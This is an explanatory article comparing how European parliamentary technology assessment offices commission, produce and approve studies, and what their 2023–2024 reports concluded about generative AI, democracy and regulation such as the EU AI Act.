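# Studies of artificial intelligence by Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices

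## What are these offices, and how does their work on AI reach the joint reports?

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform political decisions. Many European parliaments have an office or an outside institute that does this work for their members. These bodies belong to a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), and write a joint report on one theme every year. In 2023 the theme was generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code. In 2024 it was AI and democracy.

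Someone assessing a chatbot mostly wants to know who will use it, who may lose out, which laws already cover it and what a parliament could still change. In *Generative KI und Demokratie*, a study for the Austrian parliament, Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues (2025) list the standards of technology assessment: interdisciplinary research, equal distance from all parties, attention to every relevant viewpoint, and openness about the values and interests involved. They write that technology assessment in principle makes no statements about what ought to happen, though they take the preservation of liberal democracy as given.

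Parliaments want their own source of information because the other sources have interests. A government can turn to its ministries, and technology companies readily explain their products to legislators. Members of parliament have to judge both, usually with a small staff and no technical training. Their questions can be quite basic. In EPTA's 2023 joint report, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, two Austrian members wanted to know how the technology works, where people could apply it and with what consequences.

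Three of the seven main offices are part of their parliaments. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a unit that writes short briefings for both Houses. France's Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST) is a committee of deputies and senators who write its reports. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) also consists of elected members, but outside researchers write many of its studies. The other four offices are outside their parliaments. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which published five reports totalling 1,000 pages in 2023. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) belongs to the Austrian Academy of Sciences and takes commissions from parliament. The Rathenau Instituut in The Hague informs the Dutch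 parliament and also tries to stir public debate. The Norwegian Board of Technology is an independent public body that advises the government and the Storting, Norway's parliament.

The EPTA network had 14 full and 11 associate members when its *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* came out in 2024. By mid-2026, the member list beside *Generative AI and democracy* in EPTA's project database showed 14 full and 10 associate members. The full members include the European Parliament and the region of Catalonia, and the associates include Japan, South Korea, Chile and the United States. Each year one member holds the presidency, leads the joint report and hosts a conference about it. The other members send country chapters, and an editorial team writes a summary to precede them.

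### Generative AI, 2023

Catalonia's parliamentary advisory board for science and technology, CAPCIT, held the presidency in 2023. The report appeared for a conference in the Catalan parliament on 9 October, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its 15 country chapters cover different topics. The chapters from Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland are about democracy, those from Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom are about work, and Catalonia's is about education. The other four, from the European Parliament, France, Germany and Japan, have general titles.

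The summary has a part on health, although no chapter title mentions the subject. For that part, the editors, who came from the Catalan, Danish, German and Norwegian offices, drew on a 2022 study of AI in the clinic by the Norwegian Board of Technology. A national study can therefore inform the summary without appearing in a chapter. Much of the health part, however, concerns AI in general, including the passage on sensor wristbands that monitor patients at home.

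The network also tried to find out what politicians thought. Members of parliament received six questions:

- What first comes to mind when you hear "generative artificial intelligence"?
- Is there a relationship between it and democracy?
- Which policy areas will most likely have to deal with it?
- How might it affect jobs and work?
- Has your parliament discussed it, or does it plan to?
- What knowledge do you need to make decisions about it, and how can your TA office help?

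Most of the members who answered described AI as a tool with opportunities and risks. When asked about democracy, they mainly expressed worries, above all about disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread on purpose. They were more balanced about work and expected AI to replace tasks more than entire jobs. This evidence is thin, partly because the editors write of "most" members without giving a total. In Austria, the questions went out as the summer recess began, and two of five possible answers arrived in time, one from the Greens and one from the Social Democrats.

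In their own conclusions, EPTA's editors warned that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are designed to produce plausible text rather than true text, that nobody can explain well why a model gives a particular answer, and that a handful of companies own most of the applications. They also saw benefits for democracy, since translating and simplifying difficult texts could help more people take part in politics. They called the effect on employment "far from certain". Some offices also worried about their own work. ITA wrote that technology assessment sometimes "has to be even faster than before", and TAB wrote that its established procedures need to be tested.

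### The same three topics for everyone, 2024

The Norwegian Board of Technology, which held the presidency in 2024, gave members less choice by setting every office the same three topics: AI in political campaigning and public debate, AI in parliaments and the public sector, and democratic control and governance of AI. All 15 contributors from the previous year took part again, and Luxembourg, Poland, Spain and the United States joined them, bringing the number of chapters to 19. Three Norwegian editors, Tore Tennøe, Jonas Engestøl Wettre and Hanne Sofie Lindahl, then wrote a 14-page summary for policymakers, in time for a conference in Oslo on 21 October with representatives of 27 parliaments. TAB translated the summary and its own chapter into German for members of parliament and the public, according to ITA's *Artificial intelligence and democracy*.

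Shared headings make the chapters easy to compare, but they also lead authors to write about what parliaments, ministries and governments are doing. Two of the three topics are largely about this activity, which an office can describe without having studied anything itself.

### Austria, from a short note to a full study

ITA's 2024 chapter goes back to a short note rather than a full study. The note appeared in the May 2023 edition of *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a collection on new technologies that ITA prepares for parliament twice a year with a partner institute in Karlsruhe. Gudowsky-Blatakes, Kehl and colleagues (2023) gave generative AI six pages in that edition, which also covered artificial wombs, weight-loss drugs and large heat pumps. They explained that such systems string together probable words without understanding them. The answers are therefore often wrong, yet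 coherent enough to convince most people, which makes fake news easy to produce and public opinion easier to manipulate. They saw this as a great danger for democracy. Their proposals for further research, however, concerned research funding priorities, AI in public administration, and education.

Members of parliament themselves then asked how a democracy can deal with this new kind of manipulation and how anyone can recognise it. All the parliamentary groups agreed to commission a study. ITA announced the commission in *New parliamentary study on generative AI and democracy* (2024), dated 29 February, and worked on the project from March 2024 to January 2025. EPTA's database gives the end date as October 2024, which was also the month of the joint report.

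When ITA wrote its country chapter, it had only an interim report, which it had delivered in June and which an advisory group of members of parliament had discussed in July. ITA said in the chapter that this report covered the state of the technology and its opportunities but had only just started on the risks. ITA carried over the report's table of possible uses in the media, access to information, political debate and everyday political work. It also carried over a provisional judgement that deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images or recordings, could quickly change the conditions for democratic processes, so that systemic consequences "cannot be ruled out". The chapter describes the note of May 2023 as a "mini assessment" of generative AI's impact on politics, but the note covered more than that.

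The final study has the opposite balance, with 11 pages on opportunities and 39 on risks. Nentwich and colleagues, who also used interviews and a workshop, found that people with virtually no prior knowledge can now cheaply deceive at least non-experts. Identifying AI-made content by technical means will probably remain almost impossible, even in the long run. Generative AI worsens existing problems in public debate, such as hate speech and echo chambers, by making misleading content and fake accounts easier to create. It also brings new problems. Models can reproduce bias and false claims from their training data, and they output made-up facts. Nentwich and colleagues expect the range of views in public debate to narrow in the medium term. Deepfakes can discredit politicians, parties and the press. The study also lists the growing power of a few technology companies, foreign influence campaigns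 and cybercrime as threats. But the researchers did not see large-scale use of these tools in Europe or Austria, or a massive problem as yet, so most of the 39 pages concern what could happen.

They judged that regulation alone would not be enough and drew up a mix of measures for parliament, including a commission of inquiry on democracy and AI, a code of conduct for AI in politics, citizens' forums, far more teaching of media and AI skills, comprehensive labelling of AI content, and an annual monitoring report on digital political communication. They want parliament to discuss legal proposals that include a ban on political deepfakes meant to cause harm and a general ban on political microtargeting, which sends finely tailored messages to small groups of voters.

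Microtargeting is also the topic that the early deadline harmed most. The joint report used ITA's interim table, which lists microtargeting among the tools for everyday political work and doesn't mention a ban on it. Readers of the joint report could not have known what ITA would finally conclude. ITA's *Generative AI* (2025), which announced that the final report was available, came out on 17 March 2025, five months after the Oslo conference.

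### How much of a chapter is the office's own work

By a rough count, a third of ITA's five pages in the 2024 report concern its own research. The rest describe such things as a government flyer against disinformation, guidelines on AI for parliamentary staff, a ministry's contract with Microsoft for a tailored ChatGPT, and software that helps the tax authorities choose cases to inspect. ITA does not always give the findings of the finished studies it mentions. In 2020 it published an analysis of an automated system that the Austrian employment service planned to use to profile jobseekers and give them different levels of support. In the chapter, ITA explains what the system was for and adds that a court reviewed the case in 2023, but leaves out what its own researchers had concluded.

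CAPCIT's chapter contains even less of its own work. One paragraph covers its 2022 report on disinformation in social media, repeating the warning that AI can produce fake videos and images that are hard to detect, and the advice to improve digital literacy and use verification tools. Nearly all the rest of the six pages is about other people's activities, including a party's election poster showing an AI-made kiss between Spain's prime minister and a Catalan pro-independence leader, an algorithm that estimates the risk of prisoners reoffending, 170 AI initiatives in the public health system, and a planned register of government algorithms.

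The Swiss case shows how a member office's work reached the summary. Nentwich and colleagues note that TA-Swiss, the Swiss office, had devoted more than 400 pages to deepfakes in 2024, including a chapter on politics. The Norwegian editors included one piece of its advice, that organisations and public institutions should draw up contingency plans for harmful deepfakes. Of the 47 short country examples in the summary, this is the only one that reports a member office's own advice. The German examples, for instance, are three new federal agencies for AI in the public sector and a supercomputer. Readers can therefore use the joint report to look up what governments had done about AI by autumn 2024, but will find little in it about what the offices themselves had concluded.

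### Elections and the other findings of 2024

On elections, EPTA's editors reported that nobody had yet observed a lasting impact or a systematic use of AI to influence a vote, though they recorded attempts. In France a deepfake "niece" of a presidential candidate went viral on TikTok in 2022, and in April 2024 the Danish People's Party posted a fake video of the prime minister abolishing Christmas and Easter. In their chapters, ITA reported no use of generative AI in Austrian campaigning beyond a few hints in the press, and CAPCIT judged that none of the Catalan examples had a marked effect on a campaign. The German chapter, available in translation as TAB's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (2024), opens with the observation that the subject had drawn much public attention but produced few cases.

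The editors added that the members thought it premature to conclude that fears of AI interference had been exaggerated, because AI-made content circulates in closed chats and groups where researchers can hardly detect or measure it. The members also warned that talk of widespread disinformation may itself undermine trust unnecessarily. The timing is another reason for care, because ITA was writing during the campaign for Austria's September election, and the report came out before the United States voted in November.

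In the public sector, the editors found that simple uses such as transcription still dominated and that automated decisions were mostly ruled out. The most striking exception was in France, where a language model summarises amendments to legislation and assigns them to the right committee and ministry. The job now takes 15 minutes instead of six to ten hours. On democratic control, the editors were concerned that only a few companies, most of them American, have the data, skills and computing power to build AI models. Many countries were responding with national supercomputers and language models trained on their own languages.

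The joint reports of 2025 and 2026 are about energy and urban mobility, so readers need the national publications for the members' newer work on AI. EPTA's list of new projects includes two from Germany, one on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and one on AI-assisted processing of legal norms in law-making. ITA has also kept revising its May 2023 note, and its *Foresight and Technology Assessment* (2025) contains an updated English version.

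## How does each office commission, research and approve a study?

The seven offices gather evidence in broadly similar ways, by reading the literature, talking to experts and hearing from interested groups. They differ much more in who picks the topic, who approves the text, and whether the text may recommend action to parliament. For France, Norway, the Netherlands and the European Parliament, the comparison below relies mainly on the offices' own descriptions in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. Its current version dates from January 2017, and some entries are older, so details may have changed.

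| Office | Who asks for a study? | Who writes it? | Main evidence | Who approves it? | May it recommend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | Members, parliamentary staff, POST's own team and board | Usually a doctoral fellow with a POST supervisor | Literature, an open call, up to 15 interviews | The head of POST | No |
| TAB (Germany) | Committees and party groups | TAB's researchers | Reports from outside experts, workshops | A Bundestag committee | Options only |
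| OPECST (France) | The governing bureau of either house, or a committee | Deputies and senators | Hearings, visits, official documents | The members of OPECST | Yes |
| STOA (European Parliament) | Committees and individual members | Mainly outside contractors | Contractors' research, workshops | Normally nobody votes on the results | Options |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | The board, after an open search for ideas | A project manager with an expert group | Expert meetings, hearings, citizen panels | Normally the expert group settles the conclusions | Yes |
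| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | Its board, after consulting parliament | Its own researchers | Interviews, data analysis, citizen panels | No parliamentary approval | No rule against it |
| ITA (Austria) | ITA itself, or parliament for commissioned work | ITA's researchers, sometimes with partners | Literature, interviews, workshops | No parliamentary approval | In principle no, though it proposes measures |

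### A POSTnote from start to finish

POST has 13 permanent staff and can produce about 30 major briefings a year, most of them in a format called the POSTnote. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026), written by the office's head, explains how the staff do this.

Members of both Houses, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics, and POST's staff and board add their own. Other research teams in parliament comment on the list so that nobody duplicates work. POST then judges each topic on whether a briefing would help members do their jobs, whether it would arrive in time, whether POST's way of working would add anything, and whether parliament's libraries have covered the subject or plan to. The shortlist goes to the board, made up of members from both Houses and experts nominated by the national academies.

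Once the topic is settled, POST announces the project and invites contributions through an online form, usually for six to eight weeks. It sends this call to every higher education institution in the UK. In most projects a doctoral student then does much of the research and drafting under a member of staff. Outside research bodies pay for these fellows, who stay for 13 weeks:

- In weeks 1 to 3, the fellow and supervisor narrow the scope and review the literature, including what came in through the call.
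- In weeks 2 to 5, the fellow interviews at most 15 people, among them academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants and parliamentarians. If more people need a hearing, POST groups them in roundtables.
- By week 8, the fellow and supervisor finish a first draft of no more than 3,600 words, not counting the summary, headings, tables and charts.
- Two research colleagues in parliament check the draft for impartiality and accessibility. By week 10 it goes to outside reviewers, who have ten working days. They include the board, contributors whom the text names, and the government department or regulator concerned.
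- In week 13, the head of POST and a professional editor carry out the last review.

The government sees a briefing before publication but cannot veto it. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the head decide what to include. Reviewers should comment only on impartiality, accuracy and focus.

A POSTnote contains no conclusions or recommendations from POST, which keeps the office out of party disputes. It may end with a table of "policy considerations", factors that a member might weigh when judging a policy. Producing the note still takes judgement, because 3,600 words and 15 interviews can't cover every issue. The literature review isn't exhaustive. Bennett describes it as a way to gain a basic understanding, find the main themes and identify people to interview. Since POST does not need deep technical expertise in-house, a briefing on AI depends heavily on who answers the call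 and who agrees to be interviewed.

### Germany and France divide the work differently

TAB gives politicians a larger part at the start and end of a study. About every 18 months, all Bundestag committees and party groups may propose topics. TAB's head, Grunwald (2026), writes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that they usually submit 40 to 50 requests and that TAB can handle around 12. TAB examines the requests and proposes a selection, which the responsible committee must approve by consensus. An ordinary majority vote would let the governing parties, which always hold the majority in German committees, block awkward topics proposed by the opposition.

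EPTA's older account gives a looser rule for the committee's final decision, under which a proposal passes "when a third of the committee members do not oppose it". This presumably means a third of the members can block it. Grunwald's version agrees with TAB's recent publications. TAB (2026) explains in its activity report for 2024 and 2025 that a group of rapporteurs, one from each party group, meets monthly and prepares every decision by consensus.

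TAB then commissions reports from outside specialists, evaluates them and writes its own report. The rapporteurs also discuss which expert reports to commission, so members of parliament have some influence over the evidence as well as the topic. The committee then formally accepts TAB's report. Grunwald stresses that acceptance means only that TAB has done what the Bundestag ordered, and that political debate about the content comes afterwards. TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025) explains that accepted reports enter that debate as official Bundestag papers.

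TAB sets out options and their consequences, then leaves the choice to politicians. Grunwald argues that no scientific method can find the best path, because the future depends on values. He borrows a comparison in which researchers draw the map and politicians navigate.

Before OPECST began work in the 1980s, French members of parliament considered having scientists do the analysis and politicians then draw the conclusions. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) reports that the members soon rejected this and decided to do the assessments themselves, because turning scientific results into policy conclusions is itself political and requires close knowledge of the subject.

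A committee or the bureau of either house can request a study from OPECST. The bureau may do so on behalf of the head of a political group, 60 deputies or 40 senators. OPECST appoints one or more of its members as rapporteurs, often a deputy and a senator. They begin with a feasibility study and only very rarely recommend stopping there. According to EPTA's table, they then hold hearings, visit sites and can hire consultants, with help from a parliamentary civil servant. They may investigate any state agency and demand its documents, except on military matters and state security. None of the other six offices has comparable powers on record.

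The rapporteurs present their draft and conclusions to their fellow members, who decide, usually unanimously, whether to publish. The conclusions may include recommendations and are written so that parliament can use them directly in legislation or budget debates. An OPECST report on AI is thus a statement by politicians who have heard the experts, rather than a scientific panel's verdict. The politicians choose whom to hear and write the conclusions themselves. Public hearings and agreement across parties give some protection against a one-sided report.

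### STOA's panel chooses, and contractors write

At the European Parliament, committees and individual members propose studies. STOA's panel can accept, change, merge or reject them, usually on advice from its smaller bureau. EPTA lists four criteria: relevance to Parliament's work, scientific and technological interest, strategic importance, and the evidence already available on the subject. In January 2024, for example, the panel discussed and approved one member's proposal for a study on the next EU research programme, according to minutes published by STOA (2024).

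Proposals for AI studies have an advantage in this process. According to STOA's *History and mission*, the panel made AI and other disruptive technologies a priority in February 2020. In November 2022 it kept digitalisation and AI among its three main topics and encouraged members to propose projects on those topics.

The panel's secretariat runs the projects, and its outside contractors can be universities, institutes, laboratories, consultancies or single researchers. In 2014, STOA signed framework contracts with groups of institutes, which could then apply for individual projects. One such group was the European Technology Assessment Group, which included ITA. *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016) reports that ITA had completed four STOA projects through the group by 2016. One EPTA member can therefore write another member's study, so a STOA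 study and an ITA study may not be two independent opinions.

The panel has less control over a study once the contractor has delivered it. Under the European Parliament's rules, STOA publishes contractors' studies without approving the results or voting on them, with one exception, and the results need not match the majority view in Parliament. A dispute over a report on pharmaceuticals tested this arrangement. Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* explains that the panel could withhold a report if it decided to send it to independent scientists for review. The rules did not cover whether members' questions had to be answered before publication. Ahead of its January 2024 meeting, the panel was considering whether the member in charge of a study should have a role in developing it.

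STOA's formal task allows it to give some advice. The 2004 rules, quoted in Times Higher Education (2004), required it to identify "the options for the best courses of action to take". That is close to TAB's approach, although the word "best" gives a contractor reason to rank the options.

### Norway, the Netherlands and Austria

The Norwegian Board of Technology chooses its own projects. Every two years it collects ideas from researchers, businesses, public bodies, politicians and citizens. The secretariat turns them into a list of 50 to 100, and the board picks about 20 for closer study. The programme is then settled at a workshop near the end of the year. Members of parliament give informal feedback but have no vote.

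The board's most distinctive method is the expert group, whose members come from different institutions and fields and may have practical as well as academic experience. A group usually meets six to eight times over four to 12 months. A project manager from the board leads the process and does most of the writing, but according to EPTA, the board normally leaves conclusions and recommendations to the group. The experts who examined the evidence therefore also propose the measures, which neither POST nor TAB would allow.

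The Rathenau Instituut's board selects themes after consulting an advisory council of people from academia, business, politics and journalism. The institute asks the House of Representatives for its opinion, and the education and science minister comments on the programme before sending it to both Houses. One criterion is that a theme is not yet settled in society or politics. The institute also works for government, and its researchers regularly take their findings to policymakers, including those in ministries. The Dutch parliament has much less influence over an individual study than the German parliament does.

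ITA's researchers propose topics at an annual internal meeting, and a scientific advisory board can suggest changes. The Austrian parliament, however, commissioned the 2024 study on generative AI. Such commissions are fairly new. Van Est and colleagues write that ITA had only limited contact with parliament for almost two decades, until members began to show more interest in 2012. ITA became a full EPTA member a year later.

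### Does the four-sphere model fit?

Ganzevles and colleagues tried to bring order to this variety. Earlier classifications had mostly asked how close an office was to parliament. Their model looks at its ties to four "spheres": parliament, government, science and technology, and society. They trace these ties through nine "interaction mechanisms":

- for the institution, its clients, funding and evaluation;
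- for the organisation, its board, work programme and staff;
- for a project, its team, its participants, and those who advise on it or review it.

For each mechanism, an office divided 100 per cent among the four spheres. It might, for example, credit parliament with 30 per cent of the influence on its work programme, government with none, and science and society with 35 per cent each. All nine mechanisms count equally, so a sphere's overall weight is in effect the average of its nine percentages. Four spheres allow 15 combinations of one or more leading spheres. Ganzevles and colleagues found five in use:

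| Leading spheres | Offices |
|---|---|
| Parliament | OPECST, STOA |
| Parliament and science | TAB, POST |
| Parliament, science and society | None of the seven (Flanders until 2012, Denmark from 2012) |
| Science and government | ITA |
| All four | Rathenau Instituut, Norwegian Board of Technology |

The model works well for the Dutch and Norwegian offices. Other researchers had called them "independent" because they stand outside parliament, but Ganzevles and colleagues rightly object that this label hides the fact that their governments fund them. The model can also describe how an office changes over time. In 2014, Ganzevles and colleagues noticed that ITA was moving towards the group with all four spheres, and the Austrian parliament's later commission is consistent with that.

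The shared category fits OPECST and STOA less well. Members of parliament run both, but OPECST's members write their own reports, while STOA hires outsiders and normally publishes what they deliver. STOA's way of producing a study is closer to TAB's. TAB and POST are a better match because their parliaments fund them and neither makes recommendations, although only TAB needs a committee of politicians to accept its reports.

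These mismatches come partly from the method. It weights every mechanism equally, so reviewing a draft counts as much as funding the whole office, and no mechanism covers who approves the final text. The offices also estimated the percentages themselves. The research team checked these estimates against detailed studies for Austria, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, but had no such studies for POST, OPECST or STOA.

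*Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* (Nentwich 2016) compares 15 EPTA members on features including the role of members of parliament, the office's location, its financing, topic selection, working modes, methods, staff and budget. The comparison keeps separate the features that the four-sphere model combines, though it doesn't sort the offices into neat types. It is probably more useful than that model for judging a particular AI study.

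### Are the procedures too slow for AI?

ITA and TAB both raised this problem in 2023, and the timetables suggest they had reason to. A POSTnote takes about five months, counting the open call and 13 weeks of production. TAB's programme into 2026 consists of 12 topics that the Bundestag chose by July 2024, so a study of a question that arises just after a selection round may not begin for more than a year. In Austria, 22 months passed between ITA's first note on generative AI and the announcement of its full report.

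Elections can further delay a study's approval. After Germany's early election in 2025, the Bundestag set up its new technology committee in May, but the TAB rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September. According to TAB, they first dealt with reports on infrastructure and then turned to several studies that were ready for acceptance.

The offices' main answer has been to add shorter products:

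- TAB introduced compact studies, which have less scope and depth than its full projects. It finished six short studies in 2024 and 2025, including one on deepfakes, alongside eight full projects.
- TAB also publishes profiles of about ten pages from its horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new developments. One of the 18 profiles from those two years covers AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's screen.
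- POST publishes Rapid Responses, which use parts of the POSTnote method. With the House of Commons Library, it is also developing short evidence reviews that outside experts would co-write.
- ITA can use its twice-yearly notes for parliament. The one on generative AI came out within six months of ChatGPT's release.

The Norwegian and Dutch offices had already left room in their work programmes for unexpected subjects, so the problem is older than generative AI.

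Short formats only partly solve the problem of timeliness. TAB's compact studies take less time to research, but they still need the committee's acceptance and can be delayed there, as long reports can. Publications also become outdated, and POST does not normally update a briefing when new information appears. This matters more for AI than for most subjects. Publishing a quick note followed by a full study, as in Austria, seems the most sensible answer, provided that readers can tell which one they are reading.

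### What parliaments do with the studies

POST has the clearest figures on how often its research is cited. According to Bennett, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and Library briefings cited it from January to July 2025. He considers this an underestimate. A debate counts once even if several members cite POST, as three did in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Members also use briefings without naming them, or in private meetings that leave no record.

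The figure also has weaknesses in the other direction. It includes citations in briefings by the Library's staff, who are fellow researchers in parliament and not politicians. It covers all subjects and does not count AI separately. A citation also does not show that anyone changed their mind. Bennett writes that committees mainly use POST's facts and figures to support their conclusions, and sometimes to choose inquiries or define terms. He also cites a 2023 review by Ouimet and colleagues, who distinguish three uses of research that a citation count cannot separate: to make a decision, to think about a problem, and to serve a strategic or political aim.

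For Germany, the evidence consists of downloads and examples. AI and digitalisation dominated TAB's most downloaded publications in both 2024 and 2025, but TAB acknowledges that such data cannot show how closely people engage with them. Grunwald names a few studies that had direct effects, none of them on AI. One, on nanotechnology, led the Bundestag in 2003 to call for research into health risks. He writes that most studies influence opinion more indirectly, especially when parties have not yet formed a position on a new technology. After each election, 60 to 80 per cent of the committee's members are new, and most of them have never heard of TAB.

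## What did the offices conclude about generative AI, and where do they differ?

After ChatGPT appeared, five of the offices published on the same subject in under two years. TAB's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023) came first, in April 2023, and explained to the Bundestag how language models work and where people might use them. The Rathenau Instituut followed in December with a scan called *Generative AI*, which came out in English in March 2024. POST published the POSTnote *Policy implications of artificial intelligence* in January 2024, and the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) published *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway* in June. OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) came last, in November, and covered the technology, its consequences and its regulation in well over 250 pages.

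The studies don't have quite the same scope. TAB looked only at models that process language, while POST and OPECST covered AI more widely.

| Study | Main question | Evidence | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAB, Albrecht | What can ChatGPT do, and what might follow, especially in education? | Literature, online media, two workshops | Open questions for further debate |
| Rathenau Instituut | Which public values are at stake, and what can policy do? | Literature, eight expert interviews, a workshop with officials | Five courses of action for the government |
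| POST | Which policy issues does AI raise in the UK? | POST's usual literature review and interviews | No recommendations |
| Teknologirådet | How can Norway use the technology safely and to its benefit? | An expert group | 12 recommendations |
| OPECST, Sabatou and colleagues | How does AI work, what is at stake, and who should govern it? | Hearings and documents | 18 recommendations |

### A study in ten weeks

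TAB can work quickly when the Bundestag asks it to. The research committee commissioned the ChatGPT paper on 10 February 2023, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, and Albrecht finished it by 21 April. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) announced the committee's public session with invited experts on 26 April, which was based on the paper.

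To keep to this timetable, Albrecht worked without the outside expert reports that TAB normally uses. He searched the literature, attended events about ChatGPT and held two online workshops, one with colleagues in Karlsruhe and one with other EPTA members. Little non-technical research on ChatGPT existed, so he relied more than usual on social networks and online media. He says he aimed more to collect knowledge and critical questions quickly than to establish firm evidence. With few exceptions, he included nothing published after 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4.

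He also put less weight on policy options and ended with questions about regulation, technical development, public debate and research. He asked, for example, whether existing law had urgent gaps that Germany should close before the EU's AI Act took effect. But openness about data and model behaviour, ways of recognising AI-made text, and protection of users' data seemed particularly urgent to him.

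The Rathenau Instituut worked for the Dutch interior ministry, so its first reader was the government. It calls its five proposals "policy options", but it advises the government to carry them out, which makes them recommendations in the ordinary sense. The scan urges the government to:

- make it possible to take harmful applications off the market;
- ensure that laws on data protection, copyright, competition and other matters are fit for the future;
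- invest in international AI policy;
- set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI;
- encourage public debate on whether the technology is desirable.

The Rathenau Instituut went further in an accompanying article, *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*. In it, research coordinator Linda Kool said that policies take time to have an effect, and that until then every citizen and organisation must ask whether they can use the technology responsibly. This advice is unusual for a technology assessment office because it is directed at the public as well as politicians. The institute is a little milder in the scan itself, where it asks users to decide under what conditions they want to use generative AI and reports that some researchers had called for people not to use it at all.

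### Most of the risks are the same

The offices largely agree on the risks of generative AI. Because language models can produce fluent falsehoods, Albrecht concluded that people can use them responsibly only where they can judge the output themselves or where factual accuracy matters less. He added that people tend to accept a machine's results uncritically, which makes fluent errors more dangerous. He also thought that neither automatic detection of AI-generated text nor better media skills had yet proved effective enough against disinformation.

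The Rathenau Instituut reached a similar view and judged the technology not good enough for important processes such as medical diagnosis. It also explained that bias is hard to remove because developers can curate training data carefully only when the data set is small, and these models need enormous ones. Nobody could therefore guarantee that a generative AI system doesn't discriminate.

The scan's main conclusion is that generative AI makes known risks worse and adds new ones. The known risks include discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and the power of a few technology companies. The new ones include the use of artists' and writers' work as training data, and universities' dependence on models they can neither afford to build nor properly inspect. The institute was also concerned about what people might lose by leaving too much to machines. Students who never write an essay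 from start to finish may not learn to judge one, and people who get used to an endlessly patient chatbot may find other people harder to deal with. The scan rightly presents these last points mostly as questions, since it has little evidence on them.

The reports frame political bias differently. Albrecht cited two studies that found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT's answers, one of which used the questions from Germany's official voting-advice tool. He noted that researchers could not tell whether the bias came from the training data or from later adjustment of the model. Sabatou and colleagues covered the subject in their discussion of fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model. They put it under a heading about why AIs become "woke", a word that a research office would be unlikely to choose.

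### Public values, national models or sovereignty

The offices differ more in the measures they propose than in the risks they identify. The Dutch scan is organised almost entirely around public values, meaning things that a society considers important enough to protect systematically. It groups risks under safety, human-centredness and justice, then considers their combined effect on democracy. Its proposal for public investment also follows from this approach, because a government that pays for a model can more easily insist on legal and ethical standards. The scan cites GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for which the economic affairs ministry had set aside €13.5 million.

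Teknologirådet focused more on what Norway needs to build. Four of its expert group's 12 recommendations concern language models and the machines to run them. The group says the National Library should make high-quality Norwegian texts available for training and compensate the rights holders, but shouldn't give everyone access. It wants the state to treat computing power as national infrastructure and offer Norwegian language models as a shared service. It also recommends that a research institution set quality standards, so that public bodies can make informed choices between models.

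Three more recommendations concern how the state is organised: a strong coordinator to assist the regulators of each sector, a national AI "incubator" for public administration, and a network in which public bodies solve problems together. The group also made four recommendations on public debate: labels for AI-made content, more fact-checking, a national function to identify foreign disinformation campaigns, and cross-party rules for AI in election campaigns before the 2025 parliamentary election. This is the most practical of the five studies, because many of its proposals name the body that should act and it is fairly easy to check whether Norway has carried them out.

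France's main concern was dependence on American companies. Sabatou and colleagues follow the industry from silicon and processors to finished applications. They ask whether France and Europe are "digital colonies" that have completely lost the race, but conclude that France can still defend its sovereignty as a middle-ranking power. They expect broadly positive effects on society. They also discuss language, but more as a matter of culture than of public services. One heading warns readers not to give their tongue to ChatGPT, a pun on the French expression for giving up on a riddle.

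They also compare national strategies at greater length than any other study in this group, covering Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland, then the EU and the rest of the world. They consider Germany the country closest to France and credit the Netherlands with an effective coalition of public and private bodies. They describe their own government's strategy as slow to start and mixed in its results. The 18 recommendations range from industrial policy to the global governance of AI.

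POST took the narrowest approach, explaining how far existing law reaches. Britain had no dedicated AI legislation, so laws on data protection, equality, human rights and intellectual property set the limits. In March 2023 the government had chosen a "pro-innovation" approach that relied largely on those laws and the existing regulators. POST left members of parliament to decide whether these rules are enough. The position is much the same in late 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

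### Different verdicts on the same EU law

The AI Act provides the most direct test of how the offices differ, because four of them had to judge the same law. Albrecht thought that rules covering several countries seemed especially suitable. Teknologirådet called the act a "solid foundation" for regulation in Norway, which is outside the EU. The Rathenau Instituut was much less confident. It accepted that the act would in theory allow supervisors to withdraw a dangerous system, but saw three problems:

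- Most companies that provide or use generative AI lack the expertise in human rights to check their own products.
- The number of companies, and the overlap between data protection, market and product rules, would greatly increase the work of enforcement.
- Product safety law depends on measurable standards, and human rights are hard to measure.

The third is the most serious. Someone has to decide when the risk of discrimination is "acceptable", and to whom, whereas a regulator can measure the radiation from a smartphone. The available tests for bias also rest on different ideas of fairness. The institute suggested strengthening the act with permits, or with a duty to consult the supervisor before releasing a system with a large impact.

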